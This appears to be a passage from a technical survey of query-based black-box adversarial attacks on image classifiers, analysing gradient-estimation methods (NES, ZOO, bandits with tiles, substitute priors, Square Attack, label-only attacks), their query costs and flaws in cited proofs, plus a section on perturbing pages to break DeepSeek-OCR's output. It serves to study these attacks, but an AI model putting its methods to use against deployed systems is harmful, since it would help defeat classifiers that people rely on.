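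The papers measure accuracy differently. Berahas and colleagues require the error to be at most $\theta$ times the gradient's length, usually with $\theta = 1/2$, because that is enough to prove that a line search makes progress. (A line search tries several step lengths along the estimated direction and keeps one that improves the output sufficiently.) This criterion penalises estimates of the wrong length. At $k = 100$, the minimum-norm fit is barely better than an estimate of zero, whose relative error is exactly 1, and the random-direction average is 52 times worse than zero. Ilyas and colleagues scale the estimate to length 1 and then look for a large inner product with the gradient. By that criterion, the two estimates are equally good at $k = 100$. The second criterion is the relevant one for an attack that sets its own step size.

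However, the equivalence theorem in *Prior Convictions* is weaker than it looks. It bounds the difference between the two estimates' inner products with the gradient. For $d = 300{,}000$, Ilyas and colleagues calculate a bound of $1.25\,\|\nabla f\|^2$ with 100 queries and $0.5\,\|\nabla f\|^2$ with 10. In their scaling, the inner products with $k$ queries are only about $(k/d)\,\|\nabla f\|^2$, or $0.0003\,\|\nabla f\|^2$ with 100 queries. The bound is thousands of times larger, so it doesn't show that they are close. The bound for 100 queries is even looser than the obvious limit of $\|\nabla f\|^2$, since neither inner product can be negative and the minimum-norm one can't exceed $\|\nabla f\|^2$. The published formula gives more than $2.5\,\|\nabla f\|^2$ for 100 queries, not the reported $1.25\,\|\nabla f\|^2$.

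Much of the bound's looseness seems to come from an error in the proof, which bounds each of the $k$ squared slopes and then multiplies by $d$ instead of $k$. Correcting this would divide the bound for 100 queries by 3,000, to roughly $0.001\,\|\nabla f\|^2$, which is about the right size but still larger than the inner products.

The conclusion is still correct, as the ratio of the two inner products shows. With directions scaled to an average squared length of 1, the inner product is $s^\top s$ for NES and $s^\top (UU^\top)^{-1} s$ for the minimum-norm fit, where $s$ is the list of slopes. The ratio of the first to the second lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $UU^\top$. By a standard result on random matrices, these are close to $(1 - \sqrt{k/d})^2$ and $(1 + \sqrt{k/d})^2$. For 100 directions on Inception v3, they are 0.96 and 1.04, so the inner products differ by at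 most about 4%.

The minimum-variance result for least squares fails with fewer than $d$ directions, because the fit omits the unmeasured part of the gradient and is therefore biased. The proof also requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse in that case. For $k$ much smaller than $d$, Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier result that the minimum-norm fit has the smallest variance among estimates that reproduce every measured slope. Estimates outside that group might point in a better direction, though the argument that led to $\sqrt{k/d}$ rules this out if all gradient directions are equally likely.

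### How many directions guarantee a small error

Berahas and colleagues also calculate how many random directions are enough to keep the relative error below $\theta$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For Gaussian directions and $d \ge 4$, their simplified condition is

$$k \ge \frac{36d}{\delta\theta^2} + \frac{3d + 24}{16\delta}$$

With $\theta = \delta = 1/2$, this comes to about $288d$. The variance formula suggests a much smaller number, since the typical relative error falls to $\theta$ when $k = (d+1)/\theta^2$, or about $4d$.

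A simulation in the same paper supports the smaller number. It used the sum of 32 coordinates as the function and drew 10,000 random estimates for each of ten values of $k$ between 1 and 512. With one direction, the relative error was never below 1. With 128 directions ($4d$), it was below 1/2 about half the time. The sufficient condition gives 9,231 directions for the same result.

The factor of 36 is the product of three allowances in the proof. One factor of 3 comes from treating the gradient, the curvature and the output error as separate sources of variance, and another from treating every coordinate as if it were as noisy as the one along the gradient. The last factor, 4, covers the smallest dimension allowed, and the factor needed shrinks towards 1 as $d$ grows. The $1/\delta$ comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for almost any distribution of errors, and Berahas and colleagues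 consider this dependence too pessimistic. Some of the gap between the condition and the simulation is justified, because the condition also covers curved functions and imprecise outputs, which the simulation leaves out.

The shorter paper by the same group, *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization*, gives $2d/(\delta\theta^2)$ directions for large $d$, or 512 in this example. Berahas and colleagues describe this as the number needed, but they prove only that it is enough.

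That paper's experiments also match the variance formula. The researchers estimated gradients at 100 points for each of 69 standard test functions, without output error. At a sampling radius of $10^{-8}$, these were the typical relative errors of the Gaussian average (geometric means):

| Directions | Measured relative error | $\sqrt{d/k}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| $2d$ | 0.70 | 0.71 |
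| $4d$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $8d$ | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Interpolation with $d$ perpendicular directions had an error of about 0.000004, but its advantage depended on the radius. At a radius of 0.01, curvature raised the interpolation error to 1.9, while a Gaussian average over $d$ mirrored pairs had an error of 1.3. The pairs cancel part of the curvature, so this comparison shows the effect of mirroring more than that of random directions.

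Proving how many directions are necessary is harder. For the Gaussian average of a linear function, with $d \ge 15$ and $\delta < 1/4$, Berahas and colleagues prove that $k$ must exceed

$$\frac{(1 - 2\sqrt{\delta})(d+1)}{\theta^2}$$

With $d = 32$, $\theta = 1/2$ and a 99% chance of success, the bound is 106 directions, fewer than the 128 that succeeded only half the time in the simulation. The researchers call their bound weak and leave a stronger one as an open question.

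The average-case argument gives a lower bound on the number of queries, $k$, for every method, including those that choose their directions adaptively. A relative error of at most 1/2 requires a squared cosine of at least 0.75 between the estimate and the gradient. If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared cosine is at most $(k+1)/d$, where the extra 1 allows for a guess at the unmeasured part. A method that succeeds half the time therefore needs $k + 1$ to be at least $0.375d$. The minimum-norm fit typically reaches this accuracy at $k = 0.75d$, so a better method could reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of about two.

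### Better random directions

Changing the distribution of the random directions saves very few queries unless the attacker already knows something about the gradient. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Ma and Huang (2025) looked for the distribution that minimises the variance of the random-direction estimate as the radius shrinks to zero. They scale the directions so that the estimate is correct on average, up to a constant factor. When that factor is 1, they prove that the minimum variance is $(d-1)\,\|\nabla f\|^2$ per direction.

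Directions of fixed length reach this value, including random vectors on a sphere, vectors of random $+1$s and $-1$s, and randomly chosen coordinate axes. Gaussian directions vary in length and give a variance of $(d+1)\,\|\nabla f\|^2$. Switching from Gaussian to fixed-length directions changes the typical cosine from $\sqrt{k/(k+d+1)}$ to $\sqrt{k/(k+d-1)}$, which makes no visible difference on an image. When $k$ is a sizeable fraction of $d$, making the directions perpendicular helps more, because it raises the cosine to $\sqrt{k/d}$.

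Ma and Huang also find that directions can vary in length and still reach $d - 1$ if the slope along every direction has the same size, $|v \cdot \nabla f| = \|\nabla f\|$. Constructing such directions requires the gradient, so in practice they use an estimate. They report more accurate results than standard methods on synthetic problems, and expect the method to help most when a few components dominate the gradient.

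The theorem's minimum doesn't hold for a distribution that can depend on the gradient. Suppose the gradient is $(1, 0)$, and an estimator picks the first axis with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, scaled so that the estimate is correct on average. The estimate is $(1.11, 0)$ with probability 0.9 and $(0, 0)$ otherwise. Its average squared error is 0.11, below the theorem's minimum of $d - 1 = 1$.

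An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient can't use this, because favouring the wrong axis makes the estimate worse. The variance averaged over all possible gradient directions is smallest when the random directions have a fixed length, and $d - 1$ is then the correct minimum.

### How accurate an attack's estimate must be

An attack can succeed with estimates that Berahas and colleagues would reject. Under the linear approximation, a step of length $r$ along the estimated direction changes the loss by $r\,\|\nabla f\|$ times the cosine similarity. With 100 directions on Inception v3, each step therefore changes the loss by about 1.9% as much as a step of the same length along the exact gradient would.

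Small gains add up over many steps. If the gradient stays the same, the useful parts of the steps all point the same way, while the errors point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. After $T$ steps with $k$ directions each, the total movement has a cosine similarity to the gradient of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{Tk}{Tk + d}}$$

which is almost exactly what a single average over $Tk$ directions would give. Dividing a query budget among many steps therefore costs little, and it allows the attacker to follow the gradient as it changes. When Ilyas and colleagues tuned their NES attack by grid search, they settled on 100 samples per step for a limit on the change to each pixel. For a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change they used only 10, which gives a cosine of about 0.006 at best.

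Berahas and colleagues report that with a single random direction per step, the steps have to be about $d$ times shorter, and the search takes about $d$ times as many of them. This seems to conflict with Spall's finding that simultaneous perturbation needs no more steps than finite differences, but his result describes the late stage of a search with noisy measurements, when the gradient is small and measurement noise dominates the error of both methods. An attack usually starts where the gradient matters more than the noise, so it is unlikely to save as many queries.

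When the limit applies to each pixel, FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. In the earlier sign experiment, Ilyas and colleagues set 20% of the signs correctly and chose the rest at random, so about 60% were correct. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the classifier got more than 60% of the resulting images wrong. The random signs' contributions to the loss cancel on average, so the step should raise the loss by about 20% as much as an exact FGSM step.

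To compare this with a fitted slope, suppose that the gradient's components and the estimate's errors both follow a Gaussian distribution. An estimate with cosine similarity $c$ then has the correct sign in a fraction

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$$

of the coordinates, and an FGSM step based on it achieves a fraction $c$ of the full rise. With 100 directions, 50.6% of the signs are correct and the rise is 1.9% of the maximum. Matching the 20% in the experiment takes a cosine of 0.2, or about 10,700 directions, which is 4% of $d$. Only 56% of the signs are correct at that point, but the wrong ones fall mostly on pixels with small gradient components, where they do the least harm. The same number of directions would do better still if a few large components made up more of the gradient than the Gaussian assumption allows.

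The median query count of the original NES attack is of the same order. Ilyas and colleagues used the attack to make Inception v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong label to each of 1,000 images, also with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 5,800 mirrored pairs. The comparison is rough because forcing a particular label is harder than causing any error, and the attack took many steps instead of one.

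The 60% in the sign experiment probably overstates the effect of the correct signs. The NES paper reports 78% accuracy for Inception v3, so the network would already misclassify about 22% of the images in an unfiltered random sample. Random changes of 0.05 to every pixel may also cause some errors.

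## Attacks that use returned scores

Attacks that estimate a gradient from scores mostly share one loop:

1. Estimate the gradient of a loss or margin at the current input from a batch of queries.
2. Move the input a short distance along the estimate, or along its signs.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region around the original input.
4. Stop if the classifier now errs. Otherwise make a new estimate at the new input.

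This attack is PGD with an estimate in place of the exact gradient. In the running example, let the original input be $(0.2, 0)$, which the classifier puts in class 1 with probability 0.655. The attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.2, takes steps of 0.1, and uses one mirrored pair of queries for each estimate. If the first random direction is $(1, 1)$, the estimate has the wrong sign in the second coordinate, but the step to $(0.1, -0.1)$ still lowers the probability to 0.625. If the next two draws are both $(1, -1)$, the signs are right. The second step reaches the origin, where the probability is 0.5. The third would reach $(-0.1, 0.1)$, but the first coordinate may not fall below 0, so projection moves the point to $(0, 0.1)$. The probability there is 0.450, and the classifier chooses class 2. With the exact gradient, the attack would have taken two steps instead of three.

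When the input is an image, estimating the gradient takes most of the attack's queries. No choice of directions makes it possible to estimate an arbitrary gradient with few queries, so the later attacks save queries mainly by assuming that gradients have some structure.

### From single pixels to random directions

ZOO (Chen et al., 2017) estimates gradients using central differences along one input coordinate at a time. A full gradient of Inception v3 would take 536,406 evaluations, two for each of its 268,203 input coordinates. Chen and colleagues put the time for one evaluation at tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds each, one gradient would take about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

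ZOO needs fewer queries per update because it never estimates the full gradient. It picks a small batch of coordinates, measures the slope along each, updates those coordinates and moves on to another batch. On its own, this coordinate descent extracts no more information per query than random directions would. To make the attack more efficient on large images, Chen and colleagues search for the change in a smaller space than the full image, refine that space in stages, and sample the more important pixels first. They report success rates close to those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, and well above those of attacks through a substitute model. Ilyas and colleagues report in *Prior Convictions* that ZOO still took hundreds of thousands of queries on ImageNet classifiers.

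Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, measured one slope for many pixels. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes two ways to do this. One puts the pixels into random groups, and the other measures slopes along principal components, the patterns along which the images in a dataset vary most.

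Random grouping saves queries but loses accuracy in proportion. Moving all $m$ pixels of a group together measures the sum of their partial derivatives, and the natural estimate assigns each pixel the group's average. The groups don't overlap, so their directions are perpendicular and the estimate is a projection of the gradient onto them. If the derivatives within a group are unrelated, positive and negative ones cancel, and the typical cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient is $1/\sqrt{m}$. Any other $d/m$ perpendicular directions would do as well. Grouping helps only when the pixels in a group have similar derivatives, and choosing groups at random doesn't make that more likely.

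Principal components are a better choice because they emphasise smooth patterns over pixel-level noise. But Ilyas and colleagues found that ImageNet gradients were not sparse in several bases, including principal components, so a small set of components can't capture most of a typical gradient.

*AutoZOOM* (2018) replaces ZOO's coordinate differences with an average of differences along $q$ random directions, so the attacker can choose the number of queries per step regardless of the number of pixels. It also draws the directions in a lower-dimensional space and enlarges them to the size of the image, using either bilinear resizing or an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

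The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues (2018) works in the full pixel space. For each gradient estimate, it queries 50 points around the current image, in 25 mirrored pairs, with a Gaussian $h$ of 0.001. It then moves every pixel by 0.01 according to the sign of the estimate. Five steps in the same direction take a pixel to the limit of 0.05. The attack took a median of 11,550 queries on Inception v3, or about 230 estimates, each with a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 to the true gradient.

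Ilyas and colleagues say that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. They did not run the two side by side, because ZOO minimises the Euclidean size of the change with a fixed budget, whereas their attack limits the change to each pixel and stops at the first success. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though estimating one full gradient coordinate by coordinate takes 46 times as many queries as the median NES attack. They cite a commercial image classifier that charged at least \$2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond a free allowance. At that price, the median NES attack would cost about \$28, and one full gradient by central differences about \$1,290.

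They also compare their NES attack with a substitute-based attack by Liu and colleagues, which built its images without querying the target. Only 18% of Liu and colleagues' targeted examples produced the intended label on the commercial classifier Clarifai, while NES produced the intended label for 99.2% of images on Inception v3. The comparison is loose because the targets differ, but it shows the tradeoff between using fewer queries and reliably producing the intended label.

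### When the classifier returns only some of the scores

Some services return scores for only the top few classes. An attacker who wants to lower the current class's score can still estimate that score's gradient. But the target class is usually missing from the output at the original image, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong label has no scores for that class to compare.

Ilyas and colleagues' partial-information attack handles classifiers that return scores only for their top classes. It starts from a photograph of the target class, clipped so that every pixel is within 0.5 of the original image. The target is then among the top classes, so the classifier returns its score and NES can estimate that score's gradient. The attack alternates between raising the score and lowering the limit on each pixel's distance from the original. If a step would push the target out of the top classes,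 the attack tries a shorter one. If the shortest step also fails, it raises the limit again and continues with smaller reductions. The attack ends when the limit reaches 0.05 and the classifier still gives the target label.

When only the top class and its score were available, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a median of 49,624 queries. Withholding the other scores meant the attack needed about four times as many queries, but it barely lowered the success rate.

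The researchers also tried the method on Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with "confidence scores" that did not add up to 1. They produced an image that looked like the original photograph of skiers but that the service labeled "dog" with a score of 91%. This was a single demonstration, with a per-pixel limit of 0.1 instead of 0.05, but it shows that the scores need not be probabilities, because estimating a slope only requires a number that changes with the input.

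### Bandits: memory and tiles

In *Prior Convictions* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues started from the limit on estimating an arbitrary gradient and identified two things an attacker already knows about the real one. Gradients at successive steps have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and they remain correlated for steps as long as 4.0 in Euclidean length, a typical limit for the whole change to the image. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar partial derivatives, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are themselves similar.

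To use the first, they borrowed from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which the player learns only the loss of the option chosen. The attack keeps a vector $v$, its running guess at the gradient. In each round it draws a random direction $u$ and queries two points, $x + h(v + \delta u)$ and $x + h(v - \delta u)$, where $\delta$ sets how far the queries depart from the guess. By the Taylor formula,

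$$\frac{L(x + h(v + \delta u)) - L(x + h(v - \delta u))}{h\delta} \approx 2\,u \cdot \nabla L(x)$$

The attack multiplies $u$ by a multiple of this number, adds the result to $v$, moves the image a short way along $v$, projects it, and starts the next round. In the version for Euclidean limits, $v$ is a running sum of NES estimates, each computed from one mirrored pair at that round's image. The version for per-pixel limits uses a multiplicative update that keeps every entry of $v$ between $-1$ and $1$.

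NES, by contrast, discards each gradient estimate after one step. The useful parts of many small steps still add up in the image, but clipping erases some of this progress. With steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.05, once random errors have moved a pixel to its limit, further steps in that direction don't change it. This is probably one reason why a separate running estimate helps.

The attack uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels by dividing the image into square tiles and giving all the pixels in a tile the same value in $v$, separately for each colour. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, an attack on Inception v3 has about 7,500 unknowns to estimate instead of 268,203.

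Whether tiling helps depends on how well the tiled gradient matches the real one. With tiles of side $t$, the number of unknowns falls by a factor of $t^2$. For a small number of queries, the estimate's cosine similarity to the tiled gradient is then $t$ times what an estimate without tiling would have to the full gradient. If the tiled gradient has a cosine similarity of $c$ to the real gradient, tiling multiplies the estimate's similarity to the real gradient by $tc$. Tiling therefore helps if $c$ is greater than $1/t$, or about 0.17 for 6-pixel tiles. For a gradient with no spatial structure, $c$ is almost exactly $1/t$, so tiling would make almost no difference. Ilyas and colleagues took the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, averaged each one over tiles of various sizes, and found that the cosine similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

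They then attacked Inception v3 on 10,000 random ImageNet images, aiming for any wrong label and allowing at most 10,000 queries per image. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Mean queries, per-pixel limit | Failures, per-pixel limit | Mean queries, Euclidean limit | Failures, Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandits, memory only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
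| Bandits, memory and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

Memory alone halved the failures under the per-pixel limit, but the mean number of queries rose slightly because it now included harder images on which NES had failed. On the images where NES succeeded, memory alone lowered the mean from 1,735 to 1,214, and memory with tiles lowered it to 703. Under the Euclidean limit, memory made little difference, and most of the improvement came from tiles.

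The paper's text overstates some of these gains. It says the full method fails six times less often than NES under the per-pixel limit and three times less often under the Euclidean limit, but the table gives ratios of 4.8 and 2.2. It also says the method is five times as query-efficient under the Euclidean limit on images where NES succeeded, but the table gives 2,938 queries for NES and 999 for the full method, a factor of 2.9.

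The advantage also varied with the network. Under the per-pixel limit, tiles and memory cut the failure rate from 10.4% to 3.4% on ResNet-50, but only from 10.5% to 8.4% on VGG16. Under the Euclidean limit, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images on VGG16, compared with 11.6% for NES. Ilyas and colleagues tuned both attacks on Inception v3 and did not retune them for the other networks, so some of these differences may be due to the settings.

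### Better guesses: a substitute's gradient and correlated pixels

A substitute model can supply the initial guess. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) introduced P-RGF, which biases its random directions towards the substitute's gradient. It first uses a few queries to estimate the cosine similarity between the substitute's gradient and the target's, then sets the strength of the bias accordingly. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that P-RGF had a higher success rate and used fewer queries than its competitors on most of the ImageNet networks tested, which included Inception v3, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

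A substitute model's gradient can be a useful query direction even if it is only weakly aligned with the target's gradient. Measuring the slope along a direction with cosine similarity $c$ to the target's gradient captures $c^2$ of that gradient's squared length, while a random direction in $d$ dimensions captures $1/d$ on average. On Inception v3, a direction with $c = 0.05$ captures about 670 times as much as the average random one. The method can therefore work even when adversarial examples made on the substitute don't fool the target. But the attacker still needs a model trained for a similar task, which direct estimation was meant to avoid.

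Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, replaced tiles with a statistical model of how neighbouring derivatives vary together. They plotted the correlations in true gradients for 100 handwritten digits and 50 ImageNet photographs, and found substantial correlation between nearby pixels in both. Their model treats the gradient as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The inverse of $\Sigma$ has nonzero entries only for nearby pixels. In the simplest version it has two parameters, one shared by all pixels and one shared by all pairs of neighbours.

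Their estimate is a local linear fit. They treat each returned loss as a noisy observation of $L(x) + g \cdot (x' - x)$ and calculate the most likely gradient $g$ given the observations and the prior distribution. When the observations are exact, this comes to

$$w = \Sigma U^\top (U \Sigma U^\top)^{-1} s$$

If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, this is the minimum-norm fit. Otherwise the fit infers the unmeasured part of the gradient from the measured part instead of setting it to zero. Suppose two neighbouring derivatives have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, and the attacker measures only the first, finding 0.75. The minimum-norm estimate is $(0.75, 0)$, while the estimate that uses $\Sigma$ is $(0.75, 0.6)$.

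The guess would be perfect for a gradient of $(0.75, 0.6)$, but for the running example, whose gradient is $(0.75, -0.5)$, it would lower the cosine similarity from 0.83 to 0.30. Prior knowledge improves the estimate on average for the gradients it describes and worsens it for the exceptions, which may also be why tiles did not help in every case.

For a network with 150,528 input coordinates, $\Sigma$ is far too large to handle directly. Sahu and colleagues note that its inverse acts on an image as a convolution, applying the same small pattern of weights at every position, so the fast Fourier transform can do the calculations efficiently. They fit the parameters to random-direction estimates from sample images, which uses some queries in advance, and then take a single FGSM step per image. They report that this attack outperforms the bandit method, especially for small query budgets.

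### Are input gradients sparse?

A sparse fit makes a different assumption, that most of the gradient's entries are close to zero. It chooses the slope that matches the measurements while keeping the sum of absolute entries small:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{i=1}^k (s_i - u_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^d |w_j|$$

Unlike a ridge penalty, an L1 penalty sets many entries of the estimated gradient to exactly zero. If only $r$ of the gradient's $d$ entries are nonzero, in theory a multiple of $r \log(d/r)$ random measurements is enough to find them. With $r = 1{,}000$ on Inception v3 and the usual multiple of 2, this is about 11,000 queries instead of 268,204.

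Changing a few pixels can be enough to change an image's label. This is one reason to expect a sparse gradient, but it doesn't prove that the gradient is sparse, because thousands of other pixels may also affect the score. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2017) built an attack that searches for a small set of pixels to alter. Ilyas and colleagues report that its most successful version fooled the classifier on 70% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with an average of 17,000 queries.

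The direct measurement in *Prior Convictions* is evidence against sparsity, but Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge its limits. It covers one Inception v3 network with standard training, and failing to find sparsity in three bases doesn't rule out sparsity in another. A classifier with a few decisive features, as a malware detector might have, could also behave differently from an image network.

A sparse fit helps little if the gradient is not sparse. If the gradient's 268,203 entries followed a Gaussian distribution, the largest 1,000 would account for only 3.8% of the squared length, so recovering all of them exactly would give a cosine similarity of 0.20. An ordinary minimum-norm fit with the same 11,000 queries also gives 0.20, without identifying the largest entries. In practice the sparse fit would probably do worse, because the other 96% of the squared length would act as noise in its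 measurements.

The tile results are consistent with the gradient not being sparse. If a tiled gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the real one, 3% of the unknowns would hold a quarter of the real gradient's squared length, and the other three quarters would lie elsewhere. That concentration would be enough to save queries, but far too little for a sparse fit to recover the gradient.

An attacker can also restrict the change to part of the image. LIME identifies the regions that matter most to a prediction, NES estimates the gradient, and the attack alters only the pixels in those regions, so the overall change can be smaller. The attack uses LIME's coefficients only to choose the regions, which avoids the mismatch between those coefficients and the gradient. This restriction saves queries only if the random directions also stay within the chosen regions, which reduces the number of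 unknowns.

### An attack on a system that returns text

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the random-direction estimator to DeepSeek-OCR, which returns the text in an image of a page. The model provides no scores, so the researchers calculated one by comparing the returned text with the text for the unaltered page. They used a similarity ratio that is 1 for identical strings and near 0 for unrelated ones, and searched for a small change to the image that lowers it.

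Their estimate uses $q$ mirrored pairs, so each step takes $2q$ queries plus one to check the result. They set $q = 4$ and allowed 20 steps, so each page takes at most 181 queries, including the first. They emphasise that the number of queries does not depend on the size of the image, and conclude that the attack is practical even when few queries are allowed.

The statement about the number of queries is correct, but it holds for any random-direction estimator, and the accuracy does depend on image size. With four directions, the typical cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is 0.07 for a 784-pixel digit. For a colour page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which has 3.1 million coordinates, it is 0.001. Reaching 0.07 on the page would take about 16,000 directions, or 32,000 queries per step.

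Larger images also give the attacker more pixels to change, but this only partly offsets the estimate's lower accuracy. Suppose the same page has twice the resolution in each direction and the model's answer doesn't otherwise change. Each old pixel becomes four, each with a quarter of the slope, so the greatest possible rise in the loss for a given per-pixel limit stays the same. The estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient halves, and so does the fraction of that rise that a sign step achieves. Random directions made of blocks that cover a fixed part of the page would avoid this, because the number of unknowns would no longer grow with the resolution. Sun and colleagues list lower-dimensional search as future work.

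The step size makes the problem worse. The main experiment limits the change per pixel to 8/255, or 0.031, and uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.03. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by about the learning rate, however small or uncertain its estimated slope. The attack therefore moves every pixel almost to its limit in one step, with signs that are barely better than random.

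In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, none of nine English pages reached the success threshold, a similarity of 0.05 or less, and attempts to make the model return a chosen Chinese text did not change its output. On a separate demonstration page, the output broke down, growing from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself, and the similarity fell to 0.057. The researchers had not yet run the planned comparisons with plain noise of the same strength, so it isn't clear that the gradient estimate contributed to the failure. They acknowledge this and make no general claim of success.

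The output can also have flat stretches, where a tiny change to the image may leave the text unchanged. The test system also rounds pixels to whole brightness levels and compresses the image as a JPEG before reading it. The researchers therefore consider values of $h$ up to 4/255, about sixteen times the 0.001 used in the NES attack. As with a decision tree, the slope may be useful only if the samples are spread widely.

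### Adding curvature and reusing old queries

The attacks so far use only the slope. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, also estimate the curvature, so that the search can take shorter steps in directions where the slope changes quickly and longer ones where it doesn't. Their estimator, ZoVH, reconstructs the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, from the same random queries as the gradient:

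$$\hat H = \frac{1}{K - 1} \sum_{k=1}^K \frac{f(x + h u_k) - b}{h^2}\, u_k u_k^\top$$

Here $K$ is the number of queries and $b$ is their average output, which replaces $f(x)$. Qiu and colleagues prove that this form of the estimator gives an unbiased estimate of the smoothed function's gradient only if $b$ is the average. ZoVH can also reuse queries from the previous few steps, treating them as if they surrounded the current input. This lowers the random error as long as the input has not moved far.

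A 784-pixel digit has 307,720 distinct second derivatives, so a modest number of queries gives only a rough estimate of the curvature. Imprecise outputs also affect a curvature estimate more than a slope estimate, because the formula divides by $h^2$ instead of $h$. At $h = 0.001$, the same output error has 1,000 times the effect. Even with exact outputs and a linear function, whose true curvature is zero, the estimate has a random error that grows as $h$ shrinks.

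ZoVH nevertheless did well in a test on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. The researchers counted the iterations each method needed for its first success, averaged over ten runs. Basic random-direction search took 1,629, and HiZOO, an earlier curvature method, took 1,045. ZoAR, a method that reuses old queries but ignores curvature, took 538. ZoVH took 536 without reuse and 403 with it.

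Most of the improvement over basic search is therefore available without curvature, and adding curvature to query reuse saved another 25% of the iterations. The same percentage of queries is saved only if every method used the same number of queries per iteration. The network is also small. The curvature estimate would be much rougher on a photograph with hundreds of thousands of coordinates, and we can't infer much from the digit result about whether it would still help.

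### Does an attacker need the gradient at all?

An attacker can try changes directly instead of estimating the gradient, as in Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020). The attack picks a random square region, shifts each colour channel within it to its upper or lower limit, and queries the result. It keeps the change if the loss moves in the desired direction and discards it otherwise. It uses no sampling radius, division by $h$ or slope, and often needs fewer queries than methods based on gradient estimates. This is a serious objection to estimating gradients if the aim is only to cause an error.

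*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) recovers only the signs of the gradient's entries. The slope along a vector of signs is largest when every sign matches the gradient's, so an attacker can reverse a block of signs and see whether the measured slope increases. The method still measures slopes with finite differences, but uses them to compare sign patterns instead of reconstructing the gradient's entries.

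Random search also draws on local linearity. When $f$ is nearly linear over the size of a trial change, the trial succeeds if the change has a positive inner product with the gradient that the attacker wants to follow. Each query therefore reveals the sign of a directional derivative, and random search ignores its size. The cost of ignoring it is easy to work out for random directions of fixed length and a gradient with no structure. About half of $k$ trials succeed. Each successful one moves the input along the gradient by $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ of its length on average, and the sideways parts add up like a random walk. The total change has a cosine similarity to the gradient of about

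$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi d}}$$

when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. A minimum-norm fit with one query per direction achieves $\sqrt{k/d}$, and NES with mirrored pairs achieves about $\sqrt{k/(2d)}$. In this idealised setting, random search needs about 3.1 times as many queries as the minimum-norm fit and 1.6 times as many as NES.

If Square Attack beats gradient estimates on real images, its advantage must therefore come from something other than not estimating the gradient. The squares probably account for much of it. Like tiles, they change neighbouring pixels together, and Sahu and colleagues describe both as exploiting the same correlations in the gradient. Tiles cut the bandit attack's failure rate from 11.6% to 4.6%, so such structure can matter more than how the attacker processes the scores. A fair test of gradient estimation would use the same blocks of pixels in both attacks.

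The rest of random search's advantage is harder for gradient estimation to copy. A probe for a slope has to be small, and the attacker usually discards it after measuring it, whereas a successful trial in random search is itself progress. The trial is also as large as the limit allows, so its score already reflects any curvature and kinks along the way. A large change, such as shifting a whole square by 0.05, is also more likely to show up in rounded scores.

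Random search produces one altered input. An attacker can't use it to predict how the score would respond to an untried change, explain which pixels raise or lower the score, or obtain slopes from which to reconstruct the model's parameters. For an attacker who only wants a wrong label within a per-pixel limit, random search is the strongest baseline, and estimating the gradient is worth the queries mainly when the attacker has a good initial guess, such as a substitute model's gradient.

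## When the model returns only a label

Away from the decision boundary, a linear model fitted to labels has a slope of zero. In the running example, eight points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 0.1 around $(0.2, 0)$ all get the label "class 1", although their probabilities of class 1 range from 0.57 to 0.74.

An attacker can spread the probes widely enough that some cross the boundary. In their NES paper, Ilyas and colleagues did this by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the target class's position in the returned list of labels. When the classifier returns only the top label, this average is effectively the share of noisy copies that get the target label. They then used NES to estimate the gradient of the average. The attack worked on 90% of 100 ImageNet images, but it took a median of 2.7 million queries, about 54 times as many as when the classifier also returned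 the top class's score. Each gradient estimate uses many values of the average, each of which takes a batch of queries.

Later attacks start on the boundary itself. Let $m$ be the margin between the two classes that meet there. It is zero at a boundary point $x$, so for a short step in direction $u$

$$m(x + hu) \approx h\, u \cdot \nabla m(x)$$

and the label gives the sign of $u \cdot \nabla m(x)$. The directions for which this product is zero form the tangent plane, which separates the probes with one label from those with the other. The gradient is perpendicular to that plane, because moving along the boundary leaves the margin at zero.

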